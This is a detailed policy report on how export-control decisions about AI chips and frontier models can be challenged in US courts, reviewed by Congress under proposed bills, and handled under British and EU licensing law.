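The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The main precedent for companies in national security cases is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. A committee that screens foreign investment objected, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them.

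The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could challenge the procedure because it had lost property without learning why. Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The ruling did not return the wind farms to Ralls, and the parties settled in 2015.

An American cloud company that has installed thousands of chips in Malaysia is in a similar position to Ralls if BIS tells it to stop using them for certain customers. Its objection concerns property it already owns. The Californian seller has a much weaker claim, because BIS has only refused it permission for a future sale. The Supreme Court wrote in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. If BIS had granted a licence and then revoked it, the seller would have more to lose and a better argument.

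The Malaysian operator probably has no due process claim. Foreign companies generally need property or a substantial presence in the United States to rely on the Constitution, and a data centre in Johor provides neither.

Ralls was not entitled to classified evidence, and companies that challenge the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have the same problem. *Judicial review of agency action*, a section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), says the government may submit classified information to the court *ex parte* and *in camera*, so that the judge sees it in private and the other side does not. The section also states that it creates no right to judicial review.

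A judge who sees only the government's evidence can check that it exists and supports the decision, but may not notice an error that the company could point out at once, such as an intelligence report that describes the wrong subsidiary. In a 2012 sanctions case, *Al Haramain*, the Ninth Circuit suggested two partial remedies that would not expose the evidence to the company itself: an unclassified summary, or access for a lawyer with a security clearance.

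### Anthropic's two supply-chain cases

How a company can challenge a government restriction in court depends on the statute behind it, as Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon shows. In early 2026, after a dispute over military uses of its models, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Challenges under one go to a district court and under the other to the D.C. Circuit. Neither law has the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act.

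On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government claimed in the memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during military operations. Anthropic's technical evidence showed that it had no access to a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not dispute this.

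Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. A company claiming this must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and the government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. The president had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and the memorandum included a complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Days earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models on the grounds that they were essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as a danger.

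The judge also held that the government had violated due process, exceeded the procurement statute and acted arbitrarily. She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that the president had acted ultra vires. A company challenging a decision under ECRA could still make the speech and due process arguments, but it could not claim that the decision was arbitrary, and any claim that BIS had exceeded the statute would have to meet the test in *Changji*. The California ruling would therefore have been narrower if the same facts had arisen under export control law.

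A speech claim against the June order would also have had less evidence. Commerce's letter did not criticise Anthropic, and officials had a specific security concern, however exaggerated. Lin distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case, in which hostile remarks accompanying an order were not enough because the order itself contained none and had a legitimate security purpose. The government could have compared the June letter to that order.

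The judge's due process ruling may matter more for export controls. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a Chinese military company, which damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts and forms of financial assistance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit held that these harms together entitled Hesai to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond in writing before the designation, unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

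A company on the Entity List could make a similar argument if it has enough connection to the United States, because the label also damages its reputation. But while Hesai lost the right to compete for contracts, a listed company mainly loses access to American goods, which it may never have had a legal right to buy. BIS can also argue more credibly that advance notice would let the company stockpile those goods.

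On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation by two votes to one. Katsas, who wrote *Changji*, also wrote this opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that he considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to failed contract negotiations. The majority also excused the lack of notice because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

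The two courts applied different statutes, so they could reasonably disagree about the designations' legal basis. Their disagreement about the motive is harder to explain, because both considered the same dispute. An exporter that claims retaliation cannot safely assume that another judge would interpret a similar record the way Lin did.

The government appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction of March, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to await the ruling in Washington. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case after Lin made the injunction permanent. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November,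 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### When a court suspends a decision

A company may not survive until the court rules, even if it would eventually win. To get a preliminary injunction, it must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The first condition is the hardest to meet in export cases because the ultra vires test is so demanding. Changji did not show that it was likely to win, so the court did not need to assess its losses.

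Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment could not repair. Lost revenue often does not count, because money can usually compensate for it. A claimant has a stronger argument if it cannot recover damages from the government or if its survival is at risk. Legion claimed immediate disruption and a risk to its survival, but withdrew before it had to prove either.

The last two conditions often merge when the government is the defendant, and judges are reluctant to overrule it on security. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation before it. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. The size of the loss was also in doubt. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the court's observation that Anthropic's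 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. Such reassurances to investors and customers may weaken a company's claim of harm.

Lin took 17 days to grant her injunction, which is fast. At that speed, Legion would have had a ruling on about 10 July, ten days after the order ended. A temporary restraining order can come within days or even hours, but normally lasts no more than 14 days.

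An injunction also has limited reach, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts should generally give no more relief than the claimants need. Legion might therefore have regained access to Fable 5 for its own staff while Anthropic's other customers remained cut off. The APA lets courts cancel an entire agency action, but section 4821 removes that power along with their other powers under the Act.

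Neither a court nor the Commerce Department would help the Californian seller much by suspending the refusal, because the seller would still have no licence. The judge would have to order BIS to issue one, and a judge who cannot easily review the refusal is even less likely to replace it with an approval. An injunction, like an administrative stay, is more useful against an is-informed letter or a revocation. A court can also suspend a listing.

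### Why approvals are harder to contest

A refused applicant at least has an obvious injury. When BIS approves a sale, the exporter and the buyer both get what they want, and those who object are usually worried about national security in general. Courts do not accept a worry shared by the whole public as an injury. A group that opposed the approval of 75,000 chips for Alibaba would have to show how those chips would harm one of its members, when any harm would depend on what Alibaba, the Chinese government and others did with them.

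The Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a public-interest group cannot gain standing to sue by spending its own money on a campaign. Groups can still submit arguments in other people's cases, as labour-rights campaigners did in support of the government in *Changji*. UHRP's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker* quotes a lawyer for the campaigners, who called the case the first challenge to using the Entity List to promote human rights.

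Competitors are more likely to have standing. If BIS licensed Nvidia's chips for a Chinese buyer and left AMD's application unanswered, AMD could point to a particular lost sale. An American data-centre company might sue if chips it had ordered went to China instead, since the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that this will not happen. But the company would have to prove that the licence caused its delay, and Nvidia could blame a shortage at the foundry.

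Even a competitor with standing needs a ground for its claim. BIS has wide discretion to approve exports, so an approval seldom breaks a specific prohibition. A competitor could argue that an approval violated the ban on fees. It could also cite the duty to refuse a licence that would significantly harm the American defence industry, but a court would probably treat the degree of harm as a question of fact for BIS.

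Finally, outsiders seldom learn of an approval in time to challenge it. BIS does not publish individual licences, and the House committee released its figures on chips for China months after companies had applied. By the time an opponent finds out, the chips may have left the country, and an American court cannot easily get them returned.

The last column below is an estimate based on these cases, because few companies have tested export decisions in court.

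| Claimant | Forum | Main grounds | Chance of interim relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | BIS appeal where available, then a district court | Ultra vires; due process if it loses existing rights; free speech for published code or weights | Very low after a refusal, somewhat better against a letter or revocation |
| Model customer | District court | Ultra vires; free speech | Low, and the order may end first |
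| Foreign buyer | BIS appeal if directly affected, then a district court | Ultra vires; due process only with property or a presence in the United States | Very low |
| Listed party | End-User Review Committee or a district court | Ultra vires; due process if it has sufficient American ties | Low, as in *Changji* |
| Competitor | District court | Ultra vires, if it can prove a lost sale or delayed order | Low |
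| Public-interest group | District court if a member is injured; otherwise written arguments in another party's case | Ultra vires | Close to none |

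## Scrutiny by Congress and auditors, and proposals for independent review

Courts can rarely examine whether an export decision was sensible, so most outside scrutiny comes from Congress and its auditors. If BIS licensed eight H200s for a software company in Shanghai, it would not have to tell Congress, which could stop the shipment only by passing a law.

### What Congress can find out

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code removes most APA review, but it requires the president to give the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advance notice and an explanation of any proposed amendment to the EAR. The section sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no vote. The notice requirement does not cover individual licences, and probably does not cover a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

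Congress can overturn a published rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which ECRA's exemption does not cover. Both chambers must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress could in principle have cancelled the January 2026 policy on H200s this way, but not the licences BIS issued under it.

Under ECRA, licence applications are confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. A congressional committee with jurisdiction can obtain them if its chair or senior minority member asks, but it may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures covering about five months of licensing for suppliers to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, both of which were on the Entity List. BIS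 had approved 113 licences worth some $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee's November 2026 release on AI chips for China covered approvals up to 11 May, so the public learned of them at least six months after they were granted. Earlier publication would have given opponents time to object before the first deliveries.

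Committees can also question officials and executives in public. In July, Jeffrey Kessler testified before one about the June letter to Anthropic. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Democrats won both chambers in November, and from January their committee chairs will have subpoena powers that a minority usually lacks.

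Since August 2025, a statute has also required Commerce to report to Congress every year on licence applications for companies that are in arms-embargoed countries and on either the Entity List or the list of military end users. The report would not cover the chips approved for Alibaba and Tencent, because neither company is on either list.

### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2024 on the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. It found that companies had trouble complying with the rules and that the Commerce Department had taken steps to help. These findings do not establish whether Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was approving the right sales.

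A 2006 GAO audit bore more directly on licensing decisions. BIS screens the parties to each application against an internal watchlist, and GAO found that the list omitted 147 parties that had broken export rules or that officials had already identified as suspect. Neither an applicant nor a judge reviewing a single case could have discovered these omissions.

The Commerce Department's inspector general works inside the department but also reports to Congress. In October 2019 the inspector general issued an alert about how BIS decides which metal imports to exempt from tariffs. Officials had held undocumented conversations with interested companies, which suggested improper influence. Chip licensing seems open to the same problem, since a few large companies have billions of dollars at stake and can reach senior officials directly.

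Neither auditor can suspend or reverse a licence. Their reports typically take months, by which time the chips may be abroad.

### How Congress reviews arms sales

For arms sales, by contrast, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive to notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by joint resolution. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval since 1976, none of which stopped a sale. In 2019, Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

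Congress originally reserved the power to block sales without the president's signature, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can change legal rights only by passing a law in the ordinary way. A resolution of disapproval therefore has to go to the president, who usually wants the sale and can veto the resolution.

Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before the formal notice. By long practice, the State Department shows a proposed sale to the committees in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a chair or senior minority member places a "hold", the department generally waits and negotiates, though no statute requires it to. In February 2025 the administration ignored a hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

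Another gap is that transfers below the value threshold do not require notification. In 2020 the State Department's inspector general found that the department had approved 4,221 such transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, worth about $11.2 billion in total.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which Brian Mast, the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced in December 2025, would apply a similar procedure to chips. It has no minimum value, so an exporter could not avoid notice by splitting an order. At least 30 days before approving a licence for a company from China or another "country of concern", BIS would have to send the two committees the application, including the quantity, the end user and the licence conditions. It would also have to certify three things:

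- Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms ensure that the buyer does not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.
- The sale will not reduce the supply of such chips to Americans.
- The sale will not harm America's lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power.

If BIS took the last of these literally, it could hardly sign it, because every chip installed in China narrows the lead a little unless it replaces one that China would have installed anyway. The eight H100s for the Malaysian operator would need no certification, because neither the operator nor its parent is in a country of concern.

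Congress's resolution would have to become law within the 30 days. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, which can amount to 12 calendar days. To leave any time for an override, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by about the eighteenth day. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Based on Lau and colleagues' seat counts for the new Congress, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

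Such a coalition is conceivable, because the committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. But Khawam doubts that the informal holds, which make the arms procedure work, would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose.

The amended version is stricter about the newest chips. It would require BIS to refuse every licence for chips more powerful than the H200, with no waiver, and extend the ban to many weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. This would prevent Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just below the limit. Khawam would prefer notice and review for these chips too, because a statutory ban can stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. Supporters of a ban can answer that the procedure for arms sales has not blocked a sale in fifty years.

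Both versions would cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration gives Congress a strategy on chips and AI. The cancellations would end whatever remains of the approvals for Alibaba and Tencent.

### The bills in December 2026

Most of this goes through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Senator Jim Banks put his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Kasanmascheff reports that the bill the House passed had nothing comparable. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the act in the final text, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither chamber had yet voted on that text.

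Accounts of its contents differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling chips of the Blackwell generation (the B200 and its relatives) to China, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but BIS may revise the performance limits after 18 months, as Mast's bill would have allowed. The text was not yet public on 4 December, and it was unclear whether negotiators had kept the 30-day review of individual licences. The text apparently restricts remote access to chips in overseas data centres, which is also the aim of the Remote Access Security Act.

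| Bill | Effect on licensing | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans the newest chips for China; earlier versions let Congress review other licences | Agreed for the final defence bill, not enacted |
| H.R. 5022 | Requires Congress to approve each shipment of advanced chips to China | Introduced in August 2025, with no sign of a committee vote |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American customers priority over buyers in China | Passed the Senate in 2025, then dropped from that year's defence bill |
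| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track exported chips | Agreed for the final defence bill, not enacted |

H.R. 5022 would block a sale if Congress did nothing, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act would let it go ahead. According to Congress.wiki's summary of H.R. 5022, Commerce would first have to approve the shipment after a security review, and Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution allowing it, with narrow exceptions such as humanitarian uses. A simple majority in either chamber could therefore block a sale by voting no or by never holding a vote. Any of these bills not enacted by early January will lapse.

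### An agency to review frontier models

None of these chip bills would have changed how the government handled Fable 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), published in the online defence and foreign policy magazine *War on the Rocks*, proposes a new agency for such cases. Rasser argues that the government lacked both a trusted body to check the jailbreak claim and a law suited to acting on it. In his view, officials would turn to export controls again if they had the body but no such law, and could act on unverified claims if they had only the law.

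Rasser proposes requiring a 30-day review of each frontier model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an acute threat, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order. Independent evaluators would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the courts could review the result.

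The remedy would depend on how serious the problem was:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would fix the flaw and monitor use.
- For a moderate increase in what misusers could do, the agency could restrict access and require more detailed logs.
- For a dangerous capability with safeguards that users can bypass, it could impose temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them.
- For an acute national security threat, it could issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

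Fable 5 would have needed a patch if Anthropic's account of the Amazon test was right, but it might have met the standard for an emergency order if the government's account was right. The agency would have been useful mainly for finding out which account was correct before the model had been offline for weeks.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the House published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would instead keep the power with the Secretary of Commerce but set conditions on it. The secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These orders would become the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier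 model on that ground. The secretary could still claim to be acting on another ground, such as military intelligence, one of those Lutnick cited in June.

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and that Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November and may go ahead without him. The details here come from the July text.

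Congress could also make a smaller change by restoring APA review only for orders against named companies and keeping the exemption for rules. It could add security-cleared advocates for cases that involve secret evidence. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has had a panel of cleared outsiders since 2015, and its judges can appoint them to raise arguments that the government has not.

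### One urgent order under each design

Suppose an allied intelligence service warns the U.S. government that a criminal group has used a Seattle developer's hosted model to plan an attack on water-treatment plants. The warning is secret because it comes from an intercepted call. The developer says its own tests show that the model cannot help with such an attack.

Commerce could currently try to restrict the model by letter that same afternoon, as it did in June. Nobody outside the department would have to check the claim, within 30 days or later.

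| | Rasser's agency | FRONTIER Act | APA review restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | The agency opens a 72-hour review | The secretary can suspend the model | Commerce can send a letter, and the developer can sue |
| Check by day 30 | Independent evaluators | A hearing, if the developer applies for one at once | A judge, if the developer seeks a stay |
| When the order lapses | At a missed deadline | After 45 days, unless a final order of up to 90 days replaces it | No fixed date |

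Rasser's plan puts the emergency review before the order. Read literally, it would leave the model online until Thursday unless the developer withdrew it, which is a long time if the warning is right. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act on Monday without hearing the developer, if the secretary explained in writing why the danger left no time for that. Rasser's agency could close most of this gap if it could impose a narrow restriction during the 72 hours, such as blocking questions about industrial control systems.

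Rasser's plan has the better check over the following month. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has ten days to request a hearing and the secretary then has 30 days to decide, so the decision may not come until day 40. The secretary must disclose the information behind the order and bears the burden of supporting it, but also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final determination. With one exception, no court could review the order before it became final. An order as short as the one in June would probably end before a judge could consider it. Congress would, however, receive a copy within three days.

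APA review would help only a developer willing to sue. Judge Lin's quick injunction for Anthropic suggests a ruling within the month is possible. But a judge would mostly ask whether Commerce had a reasonable basis for the order, and the review would not necessarily include a test of the model.

If the intercepted call is secret, the evaluators may be able to work without it. They can test whether the model helps with an attack on a water plant, and a clear result would settle much of the dispute. Secrecy matters more if the group used an unusual prompt that the evaluators would not think of, or if the call is ambiguous about which model the group used. A cleared advocate could notice such an ambiguity but could not discuss the call with the developer, whose engineers may be the only people who could explain it.

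The agency Rasser proposes would have to publish unclassified findings and could conduct classified reviews, but he does not say whether the developer would see classified evidence. The FRONTIER Act's hearing provision requires the secretary to hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied", and that provision contains no exception for classified material. Read literally, it would force the secretary to choose between disclosing classified evidence and defending the order without it.

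### Delay, leaks, expertise and political pressure

Licensing is already slow, and congressional review would add 30 days, lengthening the recent average wait by about half. The delay would apply only to sales to countries of concern, though, and BIS expected few applications under the January policy.

For models, critics doubt that anyone can do in 72 hours what takes developers months. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking one specific claim against test results it already held from a pre-release review. This is plausible for a known jailbreak but less so for a new kind of danger. The pre-release review he proposes would not by itself have prevented the June dispute. According to CEPA, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch.

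A strict deadline can also end an order too early. If the evaluators need five weeks to confirm a real danger, the order under Rasser's plan lapses and the model becomes available again. The FRONTIER Act is no less strict at first, since the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a final order could be renewed on a fresh finding. A single short extension, with written reasons, seems a reasonable addition to Rasser's plan.

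Wider access to licence files would increase the risk of leaks. Rival chipmakers and Chinese officials would like to know who is buying Nvidia's chips and how many. The committees can already demand the same files, so the AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly change how routinely they receive them. But the House committee has published licensing figures twice in about five years, and exporters can reasonably expect it to do so again.

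Expertise is a problem for every reviewer. If BIS's forecast is right, committee staff would receive about two chip cases a week, each with technical analyses they probably could not check. Rasser wants to build his agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests models. The center has done more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five leading developers, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. The agency would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, so he would exempt it from normal government pay limits.

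Political pressure is harder to prevent by design. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, so companies could still influence decisions if Congress made them. Rasser thinks an agency would still improve on what happened in June, when a competitor's private report to a cabinet member led to a shutdown with no independent check. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it with public money rather than industry fees, accredit several competing evaluators, and require Congress to renew the agency periodically after a GAO review.

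Fixed terms protect officials only if the president cannot dismiss them early. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give that protection to the single director of a powerful agency. The published findings and automatic deadlines that Rasser proposes would therefore probably constrain a president more than the fixed terms would. A president who wanted a particular result could replace the agency's leaders, but the new leaders would still have to find evaluators willing to validate the claim before the order lapsed.

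## Licensing and legal challenge in Britain, the European Union and China

Suppose the dealer selling the eight H100s is in Manchester instead of California. The chips are still subject to the EAR, so the dealer needs a BIS licence to reexport them to Malaysia. The dealer may also need a licence from the British government, and British law determines who can contest the government's decision on that licence.

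Campaign groups have challenged export licences in British, Dutch and Belgian courts, which would be nearly impossible in the United States. The leading cases all concern arms, and no court in these countries appears to have ruled on a licence for AI chips or model weights. The arms cases still show how third-party lawsuits work in practice and what happens to the exports while a case is pending.

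### What Britain controls

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control exports of goods, electronic transfers of technology, technical assistance, and deals that British people arrange between other countries. Britain's control list mostly follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on the arms and dual-use goods they will control.

Wassenaar's entry for computers, 4A003, does not use TPP. Its measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind scientists use to simulate weather or nuclear explosions:

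APP = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weighting factor

The factor is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The entry covers computers with an APP above 70. An H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its ordinary circuits. Even with the lower factor, eight H100s score about 82 (8 × 34 × 0.3), so the dealer's server is on the list.

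Nvidia's newer B300 is much faster at AI work but has little 64-bit hardware, because AI does not need it. Eight B300s perform only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second and score at most 9. The entry therefore covers the older server but not the more capable newer one.

The dealer would still have to check the other entries. In April 2024 Britain added national controls on quantum computers, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, and the technology for making the newest type of transistor. It does not appear to have adopted the American test for AI chips or created an entry for model weights.

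The British government can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter, much as BIS does by letter. It can do this if the item may help to make weapons of mass destruction, or may be intended for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country. Britain extended the second ground to China in May 2022. Both grounds cover technology as well as goods, so the government could stop a British developer from sending its model weights to a Chinese military institute.

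Open weights have more protection. Section 8 of the Act bars ministers from restricting the publication of information, or its exchange in ordinary scientific research, unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. American developers have to rely on the EAR's exclusion for published technology, which BIS can amend, and on the First Amendment.

### How the British government decides

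The Secretary of State for Business and Trade decides applications through the Export Control Joint Unit, with advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The unit aims to decide 70 per cent of individual licence applications within 20 working days.

Officials apply the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which the government last revised in December 2021. There are eight:

1. Britain's international obligations, including sanctions.
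2. Human rights and international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war.
3. Tension or armed conflict inside the destination country.
4. Regional peace and security.
5. The security of Britain and its allies.
6. The buyer country's record on terrorism and international law.
7. The risk of diversion to somebody else.
8. Whether the country can afford the purchase.

Under the second criterion, the government will refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the items might be used for internal repression or a serious violation of humanitarian law. Chips for a foreign police force could raise concerns about internal repression. The criteria are guidance issued under section 9 of the Act. Ministers must have regard to them but can depart from them for good reason.

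In Britain, a refused applicant has 28 days to appeal, and an official who did not take part in the original decision reconsiders the case. The refusal stands during the appeal. If the appeal fails, the applicant can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was lawful and rational.

Outsiders can also seek judicial review. The Senior Courts Act 1981 requires a claimant to have a "sufficient interest", and courts generally accept that a serious campaign group has one if nobody better placed is likely to sue. That is usually the case when the government approves a sale. The claimant needs the court's permission to proceed and must file promptly, within three months at most. Filing does not suspend the licence, but the court can order a suspension.

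The time limit is awkward because the government publishes licensing figures only quarterly and some months late. The figures give the destination and type of goods, but not the exporter or buyer.

### Arms for Saudi Arabia

Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, challenged licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. The Divisional Court ruled for the government in 2017. On 20 June 2019 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on one ground. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2019) records a separate closed judgment in the case on matters of national security.

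The government had concluded that there was no clear risk of serious violations without first deciding whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the law. Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the group, explains that the court thought the government at least had to try to decide this. Secret evidence indicated that officials had made similar assessments in other contexts. Without such assessments, nobody could know how much weight to give Saudi assurances.

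The judges found a flaw in the government's reasoning and sent the matter back without deciding for themselves whether the risk was clear. They also said the government did not have to suspend the existing licences immediately.

Liam Fox, the trade secretary, told Parliament the same day that he disagreed with the judgment (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 20th June 2019*, 2019). He also promised to grant no new licences for arms that might be used in Yemen while the government considered it. That September his successor, Liz Truss, apologised because officials had granted some anyway. In July 2020 she announced that the new assessment had found any violations to be isolated incidents and that licensing could resume. The group sued again and lost in 2023.

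Its victory had therefore halted new licences for about 13 months, with some lapses, while deliveries under the old ones continued.

The case also tested how British courts handle secret evidence. They can hear it without the claimant present, while a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues on the claimant's behalf. The advocate generally cannot discuss the evidence with the claimant afterwards. The secret evidence helped the campaigners because it showed that the missing assessments could have been made.

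### F-35 parts for Israel

On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. It exempted parts sent to the shared pool that supplies every country flying the F-35 fighter, arguing that Britain could not keep parts from Israel without disrupting the whole programme.

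Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception. On 30 June 2025 the High Court (2025) refused it permission to apply for judicial review, and on 12 November the Court of Appeal (2025) refused it permission to appeal.

The government did not dispute that Israel might use the parts unlawfully, but it had decided that leaving the programme would have worse consequences. According to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, the judges called this an "acutely sensitive and political issue" for the executive, which answers to Parliament and the voters. Al-Haq also relied on treaties that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and British courts generally do not enforce such treaties against ministers.

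Neither court objected to a campaign group bringing a case, but each left the central judgment to ministers. The Saudi case failed at first but later succeeded because the government had skipped a step in applying the criteria it claimed to have followed. In the F-35 case, the government openly departed from the criteria and gave a reason. A minister may therefore be legally safer admitting and accepting a risk than denying it without checking. That is uncomfortable, although Parliament can at least question an open admission.

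### The European Union's common rules

A dealer in Rotterdam would start with Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in all 27 EU member states. Its common control list, Annex I, contains the same 64-bit entry for computers. In 2025 the European Commission added entries for quantum technology, chipmaking equipment, and advanced computing circuits and assemblies. The dealer would therefore have to check the new chip entries even for a server that scores below the computer entry's threshold of 70. The list has no separate entry for general-purpose model weights.

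Article 4 allows national authorities to require a licence for an item that is not on the list by informing the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it. It is less clear how the military ground applies to China, because the EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989 and the regulation refers to embargoes imposed by formal decisions.

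Article 5 adds a control on unlisted products that are specially designed for covert surveillance and may be used for repression. That design requirement would exclude an ordinary AI chip, even one sold to a secret police force.

For software and technology, "export" includes making them available electronically to someone outside the EU. A French developer that lets a customer in Brazil download its weights has exported them, though it needs a licence only if a control applies. A customer who sends questions to a hosted model gets no copy of the software, so the arguments about whether this is an export would be much the same as those over Fable 5. The regulation also controls "technical assistance", which includes advice given electronically, but only in connection with listed items and the dangerous uses in Article 4. A model's answer that helped an embargoed army repair a listed item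 might count as technical assistance more easily than as an export.

National authorities decide applications. Article 15 requires them to consider international obligations, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk of diversion. It also refers to the EU's common position on arms exports, whose criteria on human rights and humanitarian law resemble the British criteria. If one country has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical sale, but may still approve the sale.

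The regulation creates no EU-level appeal against a refusal. An exporter uses the procedures of the country that refused the licence, and that country's courts can ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the regulation. National law also determines whether a campaign group can sue and whether exports stop while the case is heard.

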